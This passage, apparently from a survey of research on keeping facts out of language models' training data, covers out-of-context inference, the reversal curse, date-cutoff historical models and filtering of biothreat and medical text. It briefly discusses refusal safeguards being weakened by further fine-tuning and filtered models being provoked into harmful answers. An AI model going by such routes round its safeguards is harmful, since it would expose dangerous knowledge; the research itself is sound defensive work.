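H(F | T) = −Σ P(f, t) log₂ P(f | t).

H(F) − H(F | T) is the average amount of information the text provides about the fact, and it is zero only if F and T are independent. When k equally likely values remain, log₂ k bits are missing and the best guess is right one time in k. For example, if a page in the invented biographies gave someone's year of birth, 336 possible dates would remain and the missing information would fall from 16.04 bits to 8.4.

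The complexity of a fact is a poor guide to whether deleting it from the training data will hide it from a model. A random thousand-digit number is incompressible, but deleting it hides nothing if another page gives twice that number. A model can't recover the deleted result of a coin toss if nothing else in the data depends on it, even though the result is only one bit.

Nobody knows the probabilities in these formulas for real training text. A developer can give the remaining documents to a capable model and see whether it works out the fact. Success proves that the documents contain enough information, but failure shows only that this model didn't find the fact.

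### Narrowing down a city

Suppose a training text mentions an unnamed city, which could be any of 10,000. Identifying it takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. The text also gives the city's distance from various known cities, each accurate to within 250 km. For simplicity, assume the candidate cities are spread evenly over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres.

If the first known city is 10,000 km from the unnamed one, a quarter of the way round the Earth, the unnamed city must lie in a ring about 40,000 km long and 500 km wide. The ring covers 4% of the surface and contains about 390 candidates, so identifying the city takes another 8.6 bits. A second distance gives another ring, which might cross the first at right angles in two places. Each crossing covers about 250,000 square kilometres, and together they contain about 10 candidates, which leaves 3.3 bits to find. A third distance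 can rule out one of the crossings, leaving about five candidates, or 2.3 bits. A few dozen more distances, each with a different error, would usually leave only one candidate.

Each of these sentences is harmless on its own, and none names the city, so a filter that searched for the name would not remove any of them.

### Models that worked out the city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can infer facts that its training text implies but never states. They chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, continuing the finished model's training on a small set of text. This text contained only distances and compass directions, mostly between a coded city and known cities at least 2,000 km away. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance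 and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. Each coded city appeared in 5,045 examples, and the model saw each example once.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the model which city the code stood for, without including any of the distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing at random among the five cities. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a typical food of the coded city from five options, where the other four came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

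The inference seems to have happened during training, because an ordinary GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt.

Four other tasks had the same form, with a hidden value that no single example revealed:

- In the coin task, each example reported one toss, and the model had to learn how biased the coin was. A toss provides only about 0.01 bits towards deciding whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Asked directly, all the models preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The strength of the preference was enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.
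- In the function task, each example gave one input and output of an unnamed function, such as x + 14. Models could often write out the definition of a simple function but struggled with more complicated ones.
- A harder version mixed two functions and gave neither a name. Models picked out the right pair more often than the baseline, but still did poorly.
- In the parity task, each example said whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even. As with the lock code, one such sum reveals nothing about any single digit, yet GPT-3.5 gave the right digits an average probability of 80%.

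Treutlein and colleagues stress that the ability was unreliable. They chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 otherwise tended to give the wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, models named Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models' average error in predicting distances was 283 km, and a circle of that radius would contain about five of the 10,000 evenly spread candidates in the example above. The models probably found the right region and then chose its best-known city. This tendency would make an obscure fact harder to infer.

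The set-up also made the task easier than it would be in pretraining. The prompt stated that each code stood for a real city, and thousands of examples about five cities came one after another with no other text between them. In ordinary training text, the clues would be rarer and other documents would interfere more. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, so the ability may grow with scale.

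### Later tests of the same ability

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. They trained small add-on components, called adapters, and left the original parameters unchanged. With adapters in every layer, the model inferred almost nothing. With an adapter in a single well-chosen layer, it did well on a function task and partly succeeded on the city task. The inference therefore depends heavily on training details unrelated to how much information the text contains.

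The adapters had mostly learned to add a nearly constant vector to the network's internal state. Wang and colleagues suggest that this vector steers the model towards a concept it has already learned, such as Tokyo, which other parts of the network can then use. If so, this kind of inference selects among existing concepts. It would help less with an arbitrary fact that matches none of them, although the experiments did not test that.

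Other work has extended the finding to broad traits. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models fine-tuned on insecure code could state that their code is insecure. Training another model to give 19th-century names for birds made it behave in general as if it belonged to that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training data to interpret later examples. These results make inference from scattered evidence look more common than it did in 2024, but inferring a general trait is easier than identifying one obscure item among thousands.

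### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to infer a fact that a single sentence implies. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came before the description for some of the people and after it for others. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly.

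| Order in training | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the researchers gave the model a description of someone whose name had always come first in training, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding facts about other people in both orders to the training data didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset. Yet the same kind of model easily answers the reverse question when the sentence stating the fact is in the prompt.

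The training loss explains much of the reversal curse. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a model that predicts text from left to right learns from "A is B" to predict B after A. Nothing in that sentence trains it to predict A after B.

GPT-4 shows a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence, since they could not see the training text and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

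The reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare, according to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024). A fact that appears only once or twice may well appear in only one order. The paper's remedy is to train on every text a second time, with the words in reverse order but the names left intact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary training left accuracy on reversed questions near zero, even when most facts in the training data appeared in both orders. They then trained a model to restore sentences from copies with some words blanked out. This raised accuracy to 45.0% for the fictional celebrities and 99.5% for a simple artificial dataset. If the blanks never covered the first name in a fact, accuracy fell back to zero. Inside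 the network, a fact and its reverse looked like two unrelated entries. Training with blanks therefore seems to make the model store the fact a second time rather than infer one direction from the other.

Models have less trouble reversing rules. In the function task, GPT-3.5 could work out the input from the output, although it had only predicted outputs from inputs in training. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it could do this because the functions were simple and it already knew how to invert them. A model has no such knowledge to help it reverse a link between two arbitrary names.

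### Two facts from different documents

Many facts that the training text omits follow from two that it states. If Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a town called Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts of this kind. The training data included two-hop answers for 450 couples, as examples of the task, but only the separate facts for another 243.

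The models learned the separate facts about the 243 couples almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately. When they could first write out who was married to whom, they mostly got the answer right. Once the spouse's name is in the text, the model can answer an ordinary question about that person.

The models could sometimes answer immediately when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. They also succeeded about 20% of the time when only one fact was new, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and they had learned the other in pretraining, such as who created that language. The models knew about 65% of the pretraining facts, so they still failed on most pairs where they knew both facts.

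Tests with real facts can overstate a model's ability to infer facts that its training text never stated. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" correctly because it has often seen her name near those words, without connecting her birth year to the Olympics. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer could have appeared together in training.

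Experiments from 2026 mostly confirm the weakness and begin to explain it. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, and trained models with up to 774 million parameters from scratch. The models answered up to 97% of simple questions correctly, but only 1 to 2% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Accuracy on the combined questions rose to as much as 76% for people who had also appeared in statements combining two facts during pretraining, but stayed at chance for everyone else. The combined statements apparently taught the models links between particular people rather than a general skill.

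Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that small networks trained on symbols could combine two facts only if the second had been used as the second step in some training example. Without such examples, the upper layers learned only to output an answer that the lower layers had found, and could not look up another fact. Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

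A change in training can help ordinary models too. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters altered facts, such as a new citizenship for a known person. The models could state the new country but named its head of state only about 30% of the time, compared with just over 50% for similar questions about facts from pretraining. Shi then added a term to the training loss that made the phrase "the country of citizenship of" the person produce the same internal state as the name of the new country. Accuracy rose to 62–71%, without any two-hop examples in training. This single-author preprint concerns countries and other things the models already knew well, but it suggests that the obstacle is how training stores a new fact, so future methods could remove it.

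Storing facts is only part of the difficulty. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test that puts all the facts in the prompt: three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else. The best models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, answered about half of the two-hop questions correctly, while guessing would get a third right.

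This gives a developer little protection against a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because such a model only needs to recall each fact separately. Recall is still a limit when the facts are rare. If an answer depends on three facts and the model recalls each independently with a probability of one half, it recalls all three only one time in eight. Reasoning in writing also helps less when a question reverses a fact from training. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list actors and recall the mother of each, but it would need some reason to list actors.

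### What other pages reveal about Anna Weber

Suppose a developer deletes every statement that Anna Weber was born on 14 March 1951, but a local newspaper's report of her fiftieth birthday on 14 March 2001 remains, as it may. The report fully implies her birth date, so the date's conditional information is zero. A search for "1951" would miss the report, but any model that retained it could subtract to get the year. However, the report is also a long-tail fact. Based on Chang and colleagues' measurements of forgetting, a model trained on it once, long before the end of training, would probably not retain it.

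If the only clue to a woman's birth date is an interview from June 1991 that describes her as a forty-year-old Pisces, 30 dates are possible, which leaves 4.9 bits of uncertainty. No model can be sure which date is right, but its best guess is about 2,000 times as likely to be right as a guess made without the interview. Whether leaving the date out of the training data worked depends on the purpose, because someone who can try all 30 dates doesn't need the model to identify the right one.

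Her tennis club might announce that her membership number is the 50,000th prime. This determines the number, but as with the five-hundredth digit of π, a model that has to answer at once probably knows it only from having seen it. A model that can run a short program could compute it in under a second. If the club instead published the product of two secret 300-digit primes, the product would determine both primes, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Leaving such a fact out of the training text keeps a model from knowing it only while the calculation remains infeasible.

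Other text about a real person usually gives some clue to their birth date, because even a first name is some indication of age. Seven random digits in a telephone number are closer to being independent of other text. Once the developer has removed every page that contains Anna Weber's number or anything calculated from it, any model has a 1 in ten million chance of guessing those digits.

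## Models trained only on text from before a chosen year

To keep a fact out of a model's training text, a developer normally has to find every document that states or implies it. A date cutoff makes that search unnecessary for anything that happened after the cutoff. No page from before 1931 can state that Anna Weber was born in 1951, or imply it by mentioning her fiftieth birthday in 2001, so a model trained only on such pages has no evidence of either event. The cutoff also removes every later statement of a scientific discovery, though the observations that led to the discovery may remain.

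### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest model of this kind they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because later works were still under copyright in the United States.

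A test of what the model lacks measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The loss per byte (roughly per character) rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The researchers also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge questions. Roughly half of that gap disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

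Missing later facts can't easily explain the other half. Levine and colleagues suspect it comes from the different subject matter of old publications and the poor quality of scanned text. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Comparing the model with its twin therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) make the same point about every comparison model now available.

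talkie is also weak by current standards. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, gave it multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and it got 55.8% right. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters, got 77.4%.

### Python from examples in the prompt

The programming language Python dates from 1991, and nobody could derive its notational conventions from text of the 1920s. To test whether historical models could learn them, Levine and colleagues put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt, followed by the beginning of a new one. They tested pairs of historical and modern models of various sizes and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

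The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, which had seen code on the web, though they did improve slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a slight change to an example in the prompt.

In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. All the Python came from the prompt, but talkie may have drawn on its training for the rule that subtraction undoes addition. Levine and colleagues take its success as a sign that it understands inverse functions. The evidence is thin, because the line it changed contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the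 time, and the test allowed 100 attempts.

### Prediction error before and after the cutoff

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost all of the text came from books in Harvard's library. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries and measured how well several models predict each event's description and year. The table gives the average loss in bits per byte.

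| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Only 38 of the events took place after Llama's cutoff, so the results by decade are a better comparison than the last row. The losses of the historical models start to rise around their cutoffs, but Llama's loss stays roughly level from 1700 onwards, so the later descriptions are not harder for every model.

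But a rise in loss can reflect unfamiliar language as well as missing facts. TypewriterLM needs about 124 bits to encode a 100-byte description of an event from before 1913, and about 160 bits for a later event. Some of the extra 36 or so bits reflect what happened, while others go to words such as "television" and "Soviet", and even to the digits of a year such as 1987, which hardly any book from 1913 mentions. Llama's results can't separate the two causes because its training text includes both the later events and the later vocabulary.

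Luo and colleagues showed how much the style of the language can affect scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept scenes that need no modern knowledge, such as cooking and fishing, and had another language model rewrite about 2,000 of them in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The accuracy of talkie hardly changed, perhaps because the English of 1930 is closer to ours.

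*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found a similar effect. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes scored below chance when filling gaps in historical passages, because they assigned higher probability to modern wording than to the authentic answer.

Asking a model about events avoids some of this difficulty. Luo and colleagues described 1,744 events without their dates and asked for the year and some further information. The chat version of talkie gave both correctly for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When they accepted any correct detail not in the question, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. These results are much better evidence than the rise in loss that the cutoff removed later facts.

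The best version of TypewriterLM met the stricter standard for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, so its failure on later events is weak evidence that it hasn't learned about them. Even talkie recalled only 2.9% before it was trained as a chat model. A model could likewise have stored a fact from after its cutoff but fail to recall it when asked directly.

### A Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff

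In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) presents a model of the same name with 983 million parameters, trained on 12,262 Chinese-language books that Liu selected as written before 1840. Liu looked for a test text whose language changes little at the cutoff, and used the annals of the *Qingshi gao*, a history compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals record the affairs of the imperial court year by year from 1645 to 1911. One compiler drafted all the chapters for 1736 to 1874, so the style is much the same on both sides of 1840.

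Some years may still be harder to predict than others, so Liu divided the model's loss by the loss of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same paragraphs. If h_L and h_Q are the two losses per character, the effect of the cutoff is

[h_L(after 1840) / h_Q(after 1840)] ÷ [h_L(up to 1820) / h_Q(up to 1820)].

For Lüshi-1840, this is 1.326 / 0.958, or 1.38. Four other modern models in its place gave values between 0.99 and 1.01.

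Liu then trained two smaller models that differed only in their training text. The second model's text included an additional 2.7%, more than half of it court records from after 1820. The measure fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' losses were nearly equal for every decade up to the 1810s and separated in the 1820s, where the added records begin. This experiment comes closer to varying only the cutoff than the comparison between talkie and its twin does.

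Language still had a separate effect. A third model was trained without any books labelled as Qing, the dynasty that ruled from 1644. Its loss on the annals after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the model with the 1840 cutoff, although neither model's training data covered those years. This is presumably because the model with the 1840 cutoff had learned the official prose of the Qing court.

The loss of Lüshi-1840 also began to rise about twenty years before the intended cutoff. Officials compiled the court chronicle for the reign of 1821 to 1850 only in 1856, so a corpus that ends in 1840 contains little about the 1820s and 1830s. Much of what we know about an event comes from texts written long afterwards, and a cutoff removes those too.

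Liu's other main test used arbitrary facts. Educated people in imperial China had a courtesy name in addition to their given name, and the model had to pick the right one from four. Lüshi-1840 was right 82% of the time for people who died before 1800 and 35% for people born in 1840 or later. Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 73% to 66%. Courtesy names are often related in meaning to given names, and this regularity may explain why Lüshi-1840 did somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing on people it could not have read about.

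The smaller model scored 34% on the courtesy names of people born after 1840, with or without the additional court records. The records cover the right years but seldom mention courtesy names, and a model this small had trouble even with people born in the eighteenth century.

### How later text gets past a date filter

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws from 1933 and 1935. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a classifier that looks for anachronistic sequences of words, but they acknowledge that it missed some documents. Since models usually need many exposures to learn a fact, the classifier probably missed more than a few.

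Knowledge of later events doesn't always show in a model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers described a second world war as unlikely and predicted that in 2026 steamships would link London and New York in ten days.

Text from after the chosen year can enter the training data when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a modern document, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Modern transcription software can also insert facts that were never on the page. Levine and colleagues avoided such software for this reason, and their text had more transcription errors as a result.

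Luo and colleagues found a less obvious way for later text to enter the training data. Their library data gave each journal or series a single date, often the year of its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. They discovered this by testing TypewriterLM on later events and searching the training text for the source of its correct answers. The model gave 27 November 1918 as the date Czechoslovakia became a republic, which they traced to a report on American mineral resources from a series that began in 1882. The date in the report is 18 October, so the model had retained the year but not the day. An earlier version had learned of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

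Old Chinese books often have no publication date, so Liu first dated each one by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu noticed the mistake after giving the model a list of Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840. The model's most probable next character was the first character of the following reign name, which dates from 1851. After Liu re-dated and cleaned the books, that character ranked 203rd.

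Liu then searched the new training text for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. Liu found late prefaces, 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic, and at least four whole books that may date from after 1840. None of Liu's tests on the model had revealed this material. A developer who wants to verify a cutoff should therefore test the model and also search the training text for signs that the filter did not use.

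Training a model to hold conversations can reintroduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to rate talkie's answers, and after this training a smaller version of talkie answered in the style of a modern internet list. Luo and colleagues instead built nearly every training answer from words in a pre-1914 source passage.

### An attempt to reach the physics of the 1900s

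Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes such a test, in which a model would receive only the observations known before relativity and some consistency requirements. It names Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla, as a recent attempt.

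Hla's model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was first trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the project's description of one version, reports that the model was next trained on more physics texts and then, by reinforcement learning, on experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics. These include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the spectrum of light from hot bodies. The model had to work out why the older physics fails to explain these results. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and the project names a later version as its best.

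The score is weak evidence that a model can work out later physics from earlier text. The prompts supplied the decisive experiments, and the task implied that existing theory could not explain them, whereas physicists had to establish both for themselves. If the reinforcement learning rewards depended on agreement with modern physics, they also gave the model some information about the right answer. Explaining why an old theory fails is also easier than inventing its replacement.

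The cutoff was also later than the model's name suggests. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* reports that the physics models build on a version trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. Those texts may have contained part of the answer, because Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900 to explain the spectrum of hot bodies. A separate series from the same project, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, is limited to text from before 1900 and would allow a cleaner test.

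Even a clear failure would not have shown whether the physics of 1900 was enough to reach the physics of 1905, because the basic GPT-1900 was weak at school science. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it got only 36.7% of the school science questions right, where guessing gets about 25%.

### Later laws and later events

By 1911, some of the evidence for general relativity was already in print. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. A sufficiently good reasoner might have found general relativity from this. If so, the text of 1911 already determined the theory, much as a large number determines its prime factors.

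Most discoveries are probably not determined so completely. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that most discoveries fall between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from rules. In their theory, the training text makes some unseen statements plausible without establishing them. If each of these statements has a probability between α and β of being true, a model that proposes them will produce on average between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries per falsehood. At a probability of 20%, that is one discovery for every four falsehoods.

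Uzunoglu and colleagues tested modern models on chemical formulas and DNA changes that researchers had published after the models' cutoffs. The models had to produce exactly the published answer, and sometimes did. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Kalai and Vempala's theory links such facts to hallucination, and Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that discoveries and hallucinations both come from a model's tendency to propose something it has not seen.

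Larger models can evidently go further. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that, while they were working on the paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Mathematical results follow from axioms already in the training text, and a physical law may similarly follow from observations reported there.

Later events vary in how well they can be predicted from earlier text. Astronomers of the 1920s could calculate the date of the solar eclipse of August 1999, and so could a model that had learned their methods. A good forecaster in 1930 might have given Roosevelt better odds than most other politicians, but could not have been sure that he would win the presidency. Nothing written by 1930 could help predict which day of March 1951 Anna Weber would be born.

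## Biology and medicine filtered from pretraining data

A developer who wants to leave part of biology or medicine out of the training data has to judge every document, or even every word, by its content, because people have written about these subjects for centuries and a date cutoff wouldn't exclude them. The usual reason for filtering is the fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers already train finished models to refuse such requests, but the knowledge stays in the parameters. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the material at all, so that no one can extract it later.

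### A filter with two stages

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on filtered text. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and questions with answers. The researchers removed published biology that is merely related to biological threats, using it as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

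The filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, including about 92% of the web pages, stay in the training text without further checks. A small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then scores each remaining document, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. Preparing the labels, training this classifier and running it took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

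The researchers also tried filtering with the word list alone, removing every document with two or more of the terms. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That percentage must be lower for web pages, because relevant documents are much rarer there.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote to measure knowledge related to biological threats. In the version with hidden options, the model had only the question, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the four possible answers. Guessing scores 25% in both versions. The last column averages MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

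| Filter | Biology, options shown (868 questions) | Biology, options hidden (1,076 questions) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list for the web pages, both stages for the final text | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on general tests hardly changed, though these tests could easily miss a small loss. On one that asks for the last word of a passage, the score rose from 47% to 54% with one of the filters. Removing biology is unlikely to have caused that rise, so other differences between training runs may change scores by several points.

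Even the unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology. It scored 43% on the 868 questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text. The experiment therefore can't show how well the same filter would work on a model that learns more from the documents the filter misses.

### Answers that the options give away

A multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows. In WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option correctly answers 46% of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other models the options without the questions, and each model still got 50 to 55% right. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly and treated the remaining 868 as the better test of specific knowledge.

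| Questions | No filter | Word list only | Word list, then both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 that the options give away | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| 868 others | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

The filtered models lost 17 to 24 percentage points on the 405 questions and only about 9 on the others, though they still scored about twice as well as guessing on the 405. Many of the 405 must therefore depend on biology too, because filtering biology should not affect test-taking skill, a regularity that models can learn from exams on any subject. For example, if three options are false statements about a virus and one is true, a model that knows about the virus can pick the true one without seeing the question. So the split separates questions by whether the options are enough to answer them, and only roughly by whether they need specific knowledge.

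The remaining 868 questions also contain some cues. The reported scores imply that the three models got 27 to 34% of them right from the options alone. The filtered models, which were also given the questions, scored 34 to 35%. Cues could therefore account for most of their margin over guessing, which would explain why that margin disappeared when the researchers hid the options.

Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to contain false information, hoping that a model trained on them would know even less. Further training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The models couldn't have learned the right answers from false papers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they picked up enough of the subject's vocabulary and style to guess better.

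Extra practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points. The gap between them didn't change, so unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

### Further training on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effect of filtering lasted by training the finished models further on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added to models that had already learned the subject. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

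One would expect this if the safeguards only suppress knowledge that the model still stores. A filtered model has to learn each fact from the beginning, and models learn facts slowly. However, the 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the original training text. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a large amount and that their tests can't establish the worst case.

Filtering doesn't seem to work as well against general tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of such 1.7-billion-parameter models and found that filtering gave little lasting protection. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with any request requires no precise knowledge.

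That would fit the difference between contingent facts and regularities. Rudeness is a regularity that a model can learn from ordinary words and many kinds of text, so deleting the worst examples leaves plenty of indirect evidence. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the models in the two cases also differed in size and training.

### Medical words instead of medical documents

Removing whole documents discards unrelated text and still leaves in some text about the subject. An article about a footballer may contain two sentences about his knee surgery, and a document-level filter has to keep them or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless subject to remove and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

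The difference between filtering documents and filtering tokens matters for this training text, a collection of educational web pages, because many of the pages are only partly medical. About 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and the other 40% contained some medical tokens but no more than a tenth. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. A model can also learn a good deal from scattered tokens. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages, although its developers had meant to train it only on English.

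The researchers labelled single tokens using about 600 features that respond to medical content, found in another language model with interpretability tools. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the mark to related neighbours so that the filter would remove all of a phrase like "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier that takes little compute. It uses the words on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

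They then tried two ways of filtering. Masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each of these tokens with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but a model may still learn something about a medical word from how it affects the words that follow.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, but raised the loss on biology less. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering lowered scores on two sets of medical exam questions to about the level of guessing. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall noticeably.

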